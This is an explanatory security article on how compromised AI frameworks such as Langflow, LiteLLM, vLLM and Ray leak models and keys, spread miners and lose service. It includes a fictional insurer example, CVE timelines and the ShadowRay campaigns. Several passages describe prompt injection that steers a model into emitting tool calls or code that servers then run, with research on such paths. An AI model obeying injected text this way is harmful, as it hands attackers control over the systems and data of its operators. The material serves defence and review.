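# When an AI application framework is compromised: leaked models, stolen assets, spreading malware, lost service, and how to contain them

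## What an AI application framework does and what it can reach

An AI application framework is software that builds, connects, serves or schedules AI models and the tools and data they use. A language model by itself only turns one piece of text into another. It cannot open a company's files, store past conversations or send an email. Programmers add these abilities with other software. Many applications need the same connections, so programmers often install a ready-made framework such as Langflow, LiteLLM or Ray.

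An intruder who takes over an AI application framework can misuse the same connections that make it useful. If the framework can open a company's customer database for a model, the intruder can open it too. Depending on what else the framework connects to, the intruder may copy the company's models and private data, spend its money and computing power, spread malicious software from its machines, or shut the service down.

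Such software is now common. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) found self-hosted AI software, which an organisation runs itself, in at least 90% of the cloud environments examined, based on configuration data from hundreds of thousands of environments during 2025. Wiz is a cloud security company that sells protection for such systems and belongs to Google, as SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) noted when the report came out in April. Wiz presents the 90% as a lower bound for the environments in its data, which may not be representative of cloud environments elsewhere. "AI software" is also a broad label, so the figure does not show how common gateways or workflow builders are.

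### A question's path through the software

Staff at Tidewell, a fictional freight insurer, use a document assistant. One of them asks it whether Tidewell's policy with Arden Shipping covers water damage, and whether Arden has claimed for water damage before. The answer to the first question is in a policy document, and the answer to the second is in the claims database.

The question goes to a *workflow builder*, a program in which developers assemble an AI application from ready-made blocks that receive a question, search the documents, call a model and send the reply. Tidewell uses Langflow. The builder searches the company's policies for passages about water damage and adds them to the question. It reads the document store through a cloud role, a set of permissions that the company attaches to a cloud machine instead of to a person. It also needs a credential (a password, key or token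 that proves a right to access) for each service that a block calls. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* lists model providers, databases and third-party services as examples.

The builder also has its own database. According to Langflow's *Memory management options*, it contains chat messages, workflows, user accounts, records of uploaded files, and encrypted credentials. In the version of Langflow that the database company EnterpriseDB offers, a single key encrypts all users' stored credentials, so anyone who obtains that key can expose them all.

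The builder sends the question and the passages to a *gateway*, a framework that passes requests from many applications to many model providers. Tidewell's gateway, LiteLLM, checks the sender's key, chooses a model, forwards the request and records the cost. It sends general questions to outside providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and anything with a customer's name to a model on Tidewell's own machines. Because the gateway calls the providers for every application, it must hold the company's key for each provider. According to Microsoft (2026), a gateway also holds its own master key, the substitute ("virtual") keys it issues, its database connection details and its rules for routing requests. Microsoft advises companies to guard a gateway as they would their most sensitive store of secrets.

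The gateway also stores conversations. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database but stores logged requests and responses, and any prompts and answers it caches for reuse, as plain text. An operator can turn off the logs.

The question about Arden names a customer, so the gateway sends it to an *inference server*, which loads a model file into memory and runs the model. A model file stores a model's trained numbers (its weights), or an adapter or checkpoint made from them. Tidewell's server runs vLLM with a freely available model and an adapter, a small add-on file that the company trained on twelve years of its own claims. Only Tidewell has the adapter. The server also accepts commands that control the service. vLLM's *Security* lists commands that pause the model, abort requests in progress or update the model's weights.

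The model now has the policy passages but no claims history and no connection to the database. It outputs a short structured request that names a tool, the claims lookup, and a customer, Arden Shipping. The workflow builder passes the request to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to models in a standard format. The protocol's specification (2025) distinguishes hosts (the applications that open a connection), clients (the connectors inside them) and servers (which supply the tools and context). Langflow is the host here. The MCP server holds the database password, runs the query and returns Arden's past claims.

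The builder sends those claims through the gateway to the model, the model writes the reply, and the builder displays and saves the reply. Details of Arden's claims, which were in one database that morning, are now also in the builder's message table and, if Tidewell left logging on, in the gateway's log.

Tidewell also has a *distributed-computing system*, Ray, which had no part in any of this. It works at night, when the company retrains its adapter and indexes new policies, and divides those jobs among a dozen machines. Ray mainly controls computing power, but it can also reach whatever the jobs need, including training data, half-finished model files, and credentials for the document store. According to Ray's *Security* page, the dashboard and the service that accepts jobs give complete access to the cluster. Ray does not enforce isolation between jobs or limit what a particular developer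 may do, so a company that needs separation has to run separate clusters.

A product can fill more than one of these roles. An operator can set up vLLM to run code that a model has written, and Langflow can act as an MCP server. What an installation holds therefore matters more for judging risk than how the product is labeled.

### Code inside the framework has the framework's rights

The operating system gives each running program, or process, the rights of an account. Those rights determine which files the process may read or change and which other programs it may control. The system checks the account but not who wrote the code. If an outsider gets code to run inside Tidewell's workflow builder, Langflow, that code has the same rights as Langflow's own.

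Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. In most software, an attacker gains this ability only through a programming error, but workflow builders and distributed-computing systems are designed to run code that people send them. Langflow's *Security* page describes an editor in which developers can run any Python code with full access to the server process, its files and its network, and with no isolation between users who share a process. Ray also runs whatever code it receives. Both designs are intentional, because developers want this capability, and both projects explicitly make whoever installs the software responsible for isolation.

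The harm an intruder can do therefore depends on the framework's *reach*, meaning everything the compromised process can read, change or command, directly or through further steps. The further steps can matter more than the first. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives the example of LiteLLM, a gateway that may run with cloud permissions and connect to internal services through MCP, so a break-in can also expose the services behind it.

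Much of this reach comes through the cloud role. A program on a cloud machine can use the machine's role without a stored password by requesting temporary credentials from the metadata service, which the machine reaches at an internal address. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, these credentials in Amazon's cloud carry the role's permissions, and Amazon replaces them automatically before they expire. A stolen copy therefore works only for a limited time, but an attacker whose code is still running on the machine can request the next set.

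Tidewell could give its workflow builder a role that can read only one folder of policies, or a hurried engineer could give the machine administrator rights over the company's whole cloud account. The same flaw in Langflow would expose the builder's own database in either case. The limited role would also expose the policy folder, but with administrator rights Tidewell could lose everything it keeps in the cloud, including backups.

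Many companies run frameworks in containers. A program in a container is partly isolated. It has its own files and its own view of what is running, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A container can keep an intruder away from neighbouring programs, but it cannot protect the secrets that the framework needs inside it, and it may not restrict network access. For example, vLLM's optional demonstration tool runs model-written code in a container that has no network isolation by default, and the vLLM project warns that this code may be able to reach the internal network and the metadata service.

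Encryption of stored data has a similar limit. LiteLLM must decrypt a provider key to use it, and it derives the decryption key from a setting the operator supplies. A thief who has only a copy of the database cannot read the encrypted fields, but code running inside the gateway can read the setting and decrypt them.

Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated fit this account. On a LiteLLM gateway, attackers took provider keys and copied database tables. On a document-search platform, they intercepted new provider keys as users entered them. On a workflow tool, they read the settings of neighbouring containers and mined cryptocurrency. The argument follows from the way operating systems and clouds assign rights, so it does not depend on these cases, and three cases from one company would be weak evidence for a general rule.

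What a framework can reach also affects how to read a public notice about a vulnerability. CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed flaw, numbered so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. But a record describes a product, and two companies with the same flawed version can have very different amounts to lose. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-10134* describes a Langflow flaw, with a severity score of 10 out of 10, that lets an attacker read "every secret available to the Langflow process", and the number of those secrets depends on the installation.

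### The four harms

*Leakage*, or exfiltration, is when an attacker copies model files or private data to a place the attacker controls. Tidewell would still have its adapter and claims records, but the attacker would have copies that no one can reliably get back. A stolen model can also leak private data. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models memorise some of their training data, so a stolen adapter might reveal fragments of the claims it was trained on.

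*Theft of assets* covers money and any service the company pays for by usage. An attacker might charge model calls to Tidewell's provider keys, mine cryptocurrency on its Ray cluster, or use a stolen credential to access an account and move funds.

*Spread of malware* means that malicious software passes from the compromised framework to other machines. Within the same organisation, it spreads through lateral movement, where the attacker moves from the first compromised machine to others. It usually reaches other organisations through a supply-chain attack, where the attacker tampers with a trusted package, tool or model before its users receive it. If Tidewell shared its adapter with the brokers who sell its policies, an attacker could tamper with the file to infect the brokers' machines.

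*Loss of service* means the assistant stops, becomes too slow to use, or loses the models and data it needs to restart. An attacker may cause this deliberately, perhaps to demand a ransom. It can also be a side effect, as when a cryptocurrency mining program takes up the processors the model needs.

Security specialists often sort threats by the property they violate, as Moia and colleagues do in their survey. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its users need it. Leakage violates confidentiality, loss of service violates availability, and malware violates integrity because it is code that the owner never agreed to run. Theft of assets doesn't fit a single property. Stealing a provider key violates confidentiality, though the resulting harm is financial,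 while a mining program on the Ray cluster violates integrity and perhaps availability.

The distinction matters because a defence that preserves one property can be useless for another. A good backup will restore the assistant after an attack, but it does nothing about a copy of the adapter that has already been stolen. Breaches of integrity can also be the hardest to notice. Suppose an intruder swaps Tidewell's adapter for one that misstates which policies cover water damage. The assistant keeps answering questions, no file leaves the company, and the bill stays the same.

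## Finding the ways an attacker can take control

An intruder must gain some control over a framework before misusing its access. To find out how that could happen, a reviewer can list every interface that accepts requests, including those meant only for developers or other programs, and ask four questions about each.

1. *Can someone on the internet reach it?* A network diagram records what engineers intended, so it is better to try connecting from a machine outside the company.
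2. *Does it require a login?* The reviewer sends a harmless request without a credential, then another with a made-up one, because a login check can exist and still fail. Wiz discovered such a failure in LiteLLM this year (CVE-2026-59822). When the gateway could not validate a caller's token, it treated the caller as a user without restrictions, so any single character gave full access to its MCP tools.
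3. *Does any input end up running as code?* Such input often goes by another name, such as a custom block, a formula, a page template or the command that starts a tool. The reviewer searches the source code for functions that execute text, and traces where the text comes from.
4. *Can a model's output reach that code?* If it can, the possible attackers include everyone whose text the model reads, whether or not they can log in.

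If an interface runs code from requests and anyone can reach it without logging in, whoever finds it can take control of the server. Suppose the reviewer at Tidewell, the freight insurer, learns that Langflow's editor is open to the internet because a contractor once needed it from home, and that the server signs every visitor in automatically. Tidewell's rules about which employees may edit workflows then won't keep an attacker out. Ray's job interface should be checked for the same open access and missing login, since it runs code by design.

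Many products don't require a login by default. Wiz names Langflow, Flowise, Ollama and ChromaDB among them, and advises companies to treat any such product exposed to the internet as already compromised.

### Why workflow builders are prone to this flaw

Workflow builders run their users' code by design, including blocks that developers write themselves. The login may be the only thing that keeps the public from using this feature, so a single missing login check can give an attacker remote code execution. In an online shop, the same mistake might show a stranger someone else's orders, but the stranger would usually need a second flaw in the software to run code.

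The code can also run earlier than a developer might expect. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of a Langflow security advisory in a public database of open-source flaws, reports that Langflow executes the top-level statements in each block's code when the server assembles a workflow. A malicious block therefore takes effect before anyone starts the workflow.

Langflow (2026) introduced a beta setting in version 1.9 that lets administrators forbid custom code. IBM, which handles reports of Langflow's flaws, has since disclosed in *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* that a block for running Python functions lacked the check used in other code-running blocks. A logged-in user could therefore run code despite the setting. The setting still removes the easiest way for an attacker to run code, but it depends on developers adding the same check to every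 block that can run code.

### Two Langflow flaws and their fixes

Langflow has an endpoint (an address for one kind of request) that checks whether a developer's Python code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, the endpoint required no login, and an attacker could use it to run code on the server. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) dates the public record of this flaw to 7 April 2025. On 5 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

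Version 1.3.0 added a login but did not stop the endpoint from running the code it received. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) reports that in versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, the same endpoint ran any Python that a logged-in user sent. Requiring a login protects little on a server with automatic login, which makes every visitor a logged-in user with full rights. In August 2026 CISA listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which Field Effect, a security company, describes as an authentication bypass combined with code execution. Two days later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned that attackers were using it. A social media post that Intruder reproduces attributes the bypass to automatic login and the code execution to the old code-checking endpoint. If that is right, the 2025 fix stopped working once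 attackers could bypass the login.

CVE-2026-33017 was a flaw in the endpoint that builds public workflows in Langflow. A developer can make a workflow public, for example as a demonstration chatbot, and anyone with the link can then run it without logging in. But the endpoint also accepted an optional field containing a replacement workflow, and the server built the replacement, including any code in it, instead of the stored one. Requiring a login would have broken public workflows, so Langflow's advisory recommended removing the field. An attacker needed the identifier of one public workflow, which appears in shared links. If automatic login was on, as it was by default, the attacker could create a public workflow first.

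Langflow's advisory appeared on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, Sysdig, which sells attack-detection software, put vulnerable copies of Langflow online as decoys so that it could watch attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Four IP addresses sent the same test command, probably from one operator using an automated scanner. About an hour later, custom scripts began listing files, and one tried to download another program. At 20:55, almost 25 hours after the advisory, an attacker started copying the server's environment settings, where Langflow installations commonly keep database passwords and provider keys.

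The stolen data came from decoys, so these times show how fast attackers moved but not what any company lost. Six addresses were involved in the first 48 hours. Sysdig thinks the four scanning addresses probably belonged to one operator and the two with custom scripts to another, so there may have been only two people or groups. Sysdig's Michael Clark told SC Media (*Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours*, 2026) that they were attackers and not security researchers, mainly because they tried to download more malicious software. This is good evidence about the custom scripts but weaker evidence about the scanner, which only confirmed that code would run. A researcher could conceivably have made the 20-hour visit.

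The advisory contained a complete, tested demonstration of the attack, and OSV had a copy that included it eleven minutes after publication. Sysdig also stressed that no public exploit code existed when the attacks began, and that attackers built theirs from the advisory's description. But they had 20 hours to adapt a published demonstration, which takes less skill than Sysdig's account suggests. Defenders had no more time than that, however skilled the attackers were. Other attackers may have been quicker, since Sysdig's decoys went online only after the advisory appeared.

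### Which release fixed what

Anyone who tried to upgrade Langflow that week found contradictory advice about which version was safe. SecurityWeek's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* listed 1.8.1 as the patched version, but the advisory listed it as vulnerable. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and two large vulnerability databases listed that version as safe. Langflow's own advisory on its project page listed the patched version as 1.9.0, which was not yet out.

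In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security company JFrog, could not find the fix among the changes in 1.8.2, so they ran the public exploit against it. The attack worked on both the Python package and the official container image. It failed on a nightly build of 1.9.0, an unfinished version that the project publishes for testing. The maintainers confirmed the result. GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), a later copy of the advisory, extends the vulnerable range to 1.8.2 as of 26 March. The final record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), covers every version before 1.9.0.

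Langflow announced version 1.9 on 13 April, 27 days after the disclosure. Until then, companies could install the nightly build, take Langflow off the internet or block the endpoint, but they could not install a fixed official release.

The same endpoint had two more vulnerabilities. Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes how callers could again put their own code inside a public workflow, until version 1.9.2. Langflow also banned a list of code-running blocks from public workflows, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) describes several that the list missed, in versions through 1.10.1. A list of permitted blocks would be safer, because a new block that a developer forgot to list would be unavailable instead of open to misuse.

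On 28 October 2026, IBM described four flaws in Langflow that are fixed in version 1.13.0, released on 22 October. Two can be exploited without an account and score 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). One of these bypasses the login and the other lets an attacker run code. The third flaw lets someone with a low-privileged account use Langflow's AI assistant to run commands on the server, and the fourth exposes credentials to a logged-in user. Every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8 is vulnerable, even though 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0.

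| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Vulnerable releases | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code without a login through the code-checking endpoint | Before 1.3.0 | 1.3.0, by adding a login |
| CVE-2026-8481 | Run code through the same endpoint after logging in | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | After 1.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without a login through a public workflow | Before 1.9.0, including 1.8.2 | 1.9.0 |
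| CVE-2026-48519 | The same, through the same endpoint | Before 1.9.2 | 1.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-13448 | The same, with blocks missing from the forbidden list | 1.0.0 to 1.10.1 | After 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Bypass the login; run code without an account | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 |

An administrator should therefore run Langflow 1.13.0 or later. IBM offers no workaround for older versions. Version 1.13.0 also turns automatic login off by default, which can lock out people who relied on it. Before upgrading, The Hacker News advises backing up the database, secret key and uploaded files, and setting up an account that can sign in with a password. Reinstalling Langflow to regain access can permanently delete workflows.

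### Twenty hours, eight months and the timing of patches

The first known attacks using CVE-2026-0768 took much longer to appear. This vulnerability too lets an attacker run Python code, with the rights of root, the most powerful account on the machine. Peter Girnus and two colleagues at Trend Research reported it in July 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. GCVE (2026) dates its publication to 9 January 2026 and the first known exploitation to 29 August, 232 days later. SecurityWeek reported that within days the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 360 attempts on its decoys in Britain. The attackers were looking for environment settings, secret keys and remote access to the server.

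A published demonstration could explain the difference, though it doesn't explain the timing of attacks on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497. The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 included a demonstration, while VulnCheck knew of no public exploit for CVE-2026-0768 even when the attacks began. CVE-2026-33497 lets a stranger read files from the server, including the key that signs login tokens. Its advisory contained a one-line demonstration, and a test for it was added to a popular public scanner on 13 July 2026. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the first observed attempt to 19 August. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users, began looking for this flaw only on 3 August and may have missed earlier attempts, but it then saw none for more than two weeks. Within 13 days of the first observed attempt, 275 addresses had tried to exploit the flaw.

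Delays of several months are not unusual either. Langflow fixed CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) reported active exploitation at the end of May. Defenders evidently cannot predict from the type of flaw whether the first attack will come within a day or after half a year.

Sysdig cites a project called Zero Day Clock, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. This supports an emergency response when a flaw lets strangers run code on a server they can already reach. It doesn't justify treating every notice as an emergency, because the median covers only flaws that attackers exploited and doesn't show how likely they are to exploit a particular flaw.

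A normal patching schedule is too slow for such a flaw. Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days, and for CVE-2026-33017 an immediate upgrade was impossible. A company that hears of a similar flaw should cut off the exposed interface the same day, by closing it to the internet or turning off public workflows, and upgrade once it has confirmed which release contains the fix. To act that quickly, it needs a list of where the software runs and who is allowed to disconnect it.

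The slow cases show that old installations need attention even when seven months have passed since a disclosure without known attacks. Langflow's current release in late August was 1.11.5, while SecurityWeek reports that CVE-2026-0768 affects versions 1.4.2 and earlier. If that range is correct, the attackers were looking for servers that had not been updated for many months. Updating to a slightly newer version would not have been enough, because Vaghela's *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution* describes a similar flaw in every version through 1.7.3.

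Stolen credentials also keep working after an upgrade. If an attacker had copied Tidewell's provider keys on 18 March, installing version 1.9.0 in April would have blocked the original way in, but the attacker could still have used the keys. CrowdSec likewise advises owners to replace the signing key after upgrading.

### From a prompt to running code

None of the attacks on Langflow's public-workflow endpoint needed a language model, but other attacks work by getting a model to write code that a program then runs. These attacks usually start with *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its intended task.

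Suppose a claimant sends Tidewell a damage report containing a sentence that tells the assistant to look up a customer with a peculiar name. Weeks later, an employee asks about the claim. The workflow builder adds the report's text to the prompt, and the model outputs a request for the claims lookup with the peculiar name filled in. If the MCP server inserts that name into an operating-system command, part of the name may run as a separate command. The flaw is in the server, which treats the model's text as part of a command, and the claimant can exploit it without logging in to anything.

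Langflow's assistant writes new blocks from a plain-language description. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873*, the software ran the model's code as part of validating it, so someone who could influence the model's output could run code on the server. Version 1.9.0 fixed that flaw, but IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* describes further weaknesses in the same feature through version 1.10.3. One of the flaws fixed in 1.13.0 also involves the assistant.

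Tong Liu and colleagues made an early systematic search for such paths in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024). Their tool, LLMSmith, examined source code without running it and traced routes from a user's input, through the model, to functions that execute code. The researchers then used prompts to exploit those routes. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that they found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and that 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers. These findings show that such paths existed in several products at the time, but not how common they are in today's versions.

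A later study, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), indicates how common this path is. The team collected 2,888 distinct vulnerability records from three public databases, starting from 230 open-source AI components for which the platform Huntr pays people to report flaws. Five security researchers then read the records and reconstructed how each attack works. Only 116 of the flaws involved language models by the study's definition, and these form a dataset called LiLCVE. In 41 of them, the attack works only if a model does something. The other 75 affect software built around language models but require no action by a model. One example is a flaw that lets an ordinary request write files where it should not.

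A reviewer with one day should therefore spend most of it on ordinary software errors. The 41 make up 1.4% of the original records, but the true share may be somewhat higher because the researchers left out cases with too little evidence. These figures also count reported flaws, and attackers do not choose among flaws at random.

Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of the 41 weaknesses carry the highest severity rating. That is a larger share than in their comparison groups, although the paper's abstract and main text give different figures for the gap. In 20 of the 41, a program runs code or a formula that the model wrote. Seven involve database queries that the model wrote, and another seven involve an agent choosing a tool or filling in its arguments. In the remaining seven, a program displays or interprets the model's output unsafely. One of these was in the part of vLLM that reads a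 model's tool requests, so an inference server can have this weakness too.

The study also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. Their success rate was 10.8% lower on average than for conventional flaws. An average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. Repair can be difficult because the programmer cannot always just delete the dangerous step. For example, a tool that does arithmetic by running a model's formulas must still do arithmetic after the repair.

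Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing vulnerability rather than creating a new one. They describe eight classic web flaws that an attacker might reach this way, five with documented examples and three constructed by analogy. In one documented case, an attacker could ask for everything in the user table in plain language, without knowing the query language. The request became a database query, which the application ran with full rights to the database.

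Ma and colleagues describe the same class of flaws as threats caused by language models, but the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a cause. They classify a flaw by whether the attack needs a model, while Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify it by where the programming error is. The error is at the point where ordinary software trusts the model's output, so the repair has to go there. A program that treats this output as untrusted input can limit what any prompt achieves.

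The choice of model still affects the risk. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a vulnerable web application called TicketOracle to test *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to send network requests for them. On a cloud machine, such a request might reach the metadata service and its temporary credentials. The researchers tried five attack scenarios on seven models and found that some models were much more susceptible than others. If Tidewell tests its assistant with one model and later has the gateway send questions to another, the earlier result may no longer hold, even though the application hasn't changed.

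### What decoy servers recorded

Wiz ran decoys for 90 days to see which of these routes attackers use. The decoys imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, the document-search database ChromaDB, the model server Ollama and other AI services. Wiz describes the attackers' techniques in detail but gives no totals, so readers can't tell which attack was most common.

Decoys are also biased towards attackers who scan the whole internet for easy targets, because their operators leave them open on purpose. Someone interested in Tidewell in particular would attack Tidewell's own systems instead. And because a decoy has no real customers or business, it cannot show how many companies had left the same interface open, whether another layer of defence would have stopped the intruder, or how much a victim would have lost.

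LiteLLM lets users test a new connection to an MCP server before saving it, and the test runs whatever command the settings contain. In the flaw CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM didn't check that command. Some attackers entered one that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, returned a valid reply so the test appeared to succeed, and deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory. Any tool that tests a connection by running a command from its settings can have the same weakness, so the connection test is worth including in a review.

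Attackers also tried prompt injection on decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED. They could not see what the agent did, so they tried to make it run a command that looked up an internet address they controlled. If the lookup arrived, they knew the agent had a tool for running commands and had used it. They then had the machine fetch further instructions from a public text-sharing site, and successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the original prompts. It reconstructed a likely one from the programs that ran and from published techniques, so the evidence for the commands is stronger than the evidence for how they came to run.

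Once inside, some attackers showed detailed knowledge of the software. Those who broke into a LiteLLM gateway read its master key from the running program's memory, because the key was not stored in a file on disk. They also asked the gateway's model to identify itself, which would help them decide whether to steal the provider key or use the model at the owner's expense. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, a coding assistant.

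An attacker who combines the LiteLLM connection-test flaw with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web library Starlette, doesn't need a login. According to Wiz, outside researchers have linked active use of this combination to Qilin, a ransomware group. This is the report's only indication of harm beyond the decoys.

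## A case with all four harms: the takeover of Ray clusters

The attacks on Ray took place on companies' own machines, so they show more than decoys can about what victims lose. Ray, which retrains Tidewell's adapter at night, runs on and manages a group of machines called a cluster. Attackers took over many clusters in two campaigns, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. In the second campaign, they also stole database credentials, killed their victims' own jobs and attacked outsiders.

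Both campaigns used the server behind Ray's dashboard, a web page for watching and controlling a cluster. The server also accepts jobs, and by default it required no login, so anyone who could connect could run commands on the cluster. Bishop Fox (2023), a security testing company, reported this on 28 August 2023 to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. The public record, CVE-2023-48022, followed on 28 November. Anyscale disputes that the record describes a flaw.

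### The first campaign

Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, described the first campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The oldest trace it found was a *reverse shell*, a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, who then types commands through it. The shell dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the public record appeared. The attackers didn't need the record because submitting jobs is an ordinary feature of Ray.

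Most of the clusters Oligo identified were already running a miner or a reverse shell. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Job histories showed that attackers had also copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which a machine stores its users' passwords. Many other secrets were exposed, including database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo describes how a thief could misuse these, for example by overwriting a company's published models, but reports no case of such misuse.

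Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers. Censys' *March 28, 2024* (2024), based on the company's internet scans, lists only 315 exposed hosts. The two figures may be compatible, because Oligo also mentions hundreds of clusters with many machines each, and a scan may detect only the machine that runs the dashboard. Oligo's estimate that the affected computing power was worth almost a billion dollars is less reliable. It includes machines that "might have been compromised", and even at the highest price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year for one machine, reaching that total would take more than a thousand machines.

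### The second campaign, step by step

MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the last activity of the first campaign to March 2024. The second campaign may have begun in September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe what they and their Oligo colleagues saw of it in November 2025. They attribute it to new attackers, who used the name IronErn440. Much of the evidence comes from job histories on exposed dashboards and from the attackers' online code repository, where the researchers could compare successive versions of a script.

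The attackers first looked for clusters that would run their commands. They sent Ray dashboards across the internet a small job that only contacted a public testing service, which logs incoming connections. Each connection gave the attackers a machine's address and confirmed that it ran commands from strangers. Attackers who targeted Wiz's decoys used a similar test.

They then sent longer jobs to the machines that had responded. These jobs counted the processors, looked for Amazon cloud credentials and opened reverse shells, one of which stayed open for 22 hours. Ray keeps each job's output and error messages and displays them on the dashboard, so the attackers could read why a script had failed and send a corrected one. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the scripts, because the scripts contained thorough comments and pointless status messages. That is plausible, but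 the attack would have worked just as well if a person had written them.

The attackers then used Ray's scheduler for lateral movement. The scheduler decides which machine runs each task unless a developer assigns the task to a particular machine. The attackers' script got a list of all working machines from Ray and assigned each one a task that downloaded and ran the same malicious program.

Lateral movement usually takes a second vulnerability or a stolen password, but the attackers needed neither because any job on a Ray cluster is allowed to send tasks to the other machines. Installing security updates on those machines would not have helped, and a firewall between them would have had to block traffic that Ray needs. If Tidewell's cluster accepted one hostile job, all twelve machines would be compromised. Tidewell could limit the damage by training its adapter on one cluster, with access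 to claims data, and indexing its policies on another without that access.

To keep their access, the attackers installed a scheduled task that downloaded and ran their latest script every 15 minutes. They also set up services with names like those of system components, and added their own key to the list of keys that allow root login. If an administrator deleted the miner but missed the scheduled task, the task would soon reinstall it.

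The attackers kept their scripts on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, so they could update all their victims at once. GitLab removed their account on 5 November after Oligo reported it, and by 10 November the group was using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked the group's account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. Removing accounts interrupts updates, but it doesn't close the victims' job interfaces or delete the attackers' keys.

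The mining script counted the cluster's processors and requested 60% of them from Ray, which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret as a way to avoid notice. Individual machines could still run at full capacity, and the two researchers saw compromised machines at 99% or 100%. On one large cluster, 60% of the machines were running at full capacity, so an administrator looking for machines at 60% would have found none. The miners also ran on graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips that train and run most AI models. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory.

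Several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters. The attackers' scripts killed rival miners, blocked their mining pools and stopped any other process that used more than 25% of a processor, which training a model easily does. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers often ended their victims' legitimate jobs, so the owners lost service even though that wasn't the attackers' aim. The researchers don't report how much work was lost.

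The attackers used some clusters to attack outside servers with a denial-of-service tool, which tries to exhaust a server by tying up its connections. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the targets as production websites, but the attack used a port common among mining pools, so the targets may have been rivals. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw the attack command but do not report whether any target went down.

Compromised clusters also sent the test job to other companies' Ray dashboards. The attackers needed no tampered package to spread their malware, because each new victim had left the same interface open. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm, but they also describe each new victim first contacting the testing service and the attackers then sending the full program. They suspect that the attackers had automated this step, because the group recovered quickly from losing its accounts. The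 campaign still depended on the attackers to infect each new cluster, so it lacked a true worm's ability to keep spreading after its author has been cut off.

### The scale of the second campaign

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and includes decoys. They do not give the number of victims.

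Even Oligo's count of 200,000 exposed Ray servers is open to doubt. A caption calls it a tenfold increase since the first campaign, which implies about 20,000 servers in 2024, but the text says there were a few thousand. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys found 183,000 addresses for AI services of all kinds in October 2025, fewer than Oligo counted for Ray alone a month later. The companies may define an exposed server differently, and Censys may not have included Ray. Exposure was clearly widespread, but Oligo's figure is too uncertain to use in estimating how many companies were at risk.

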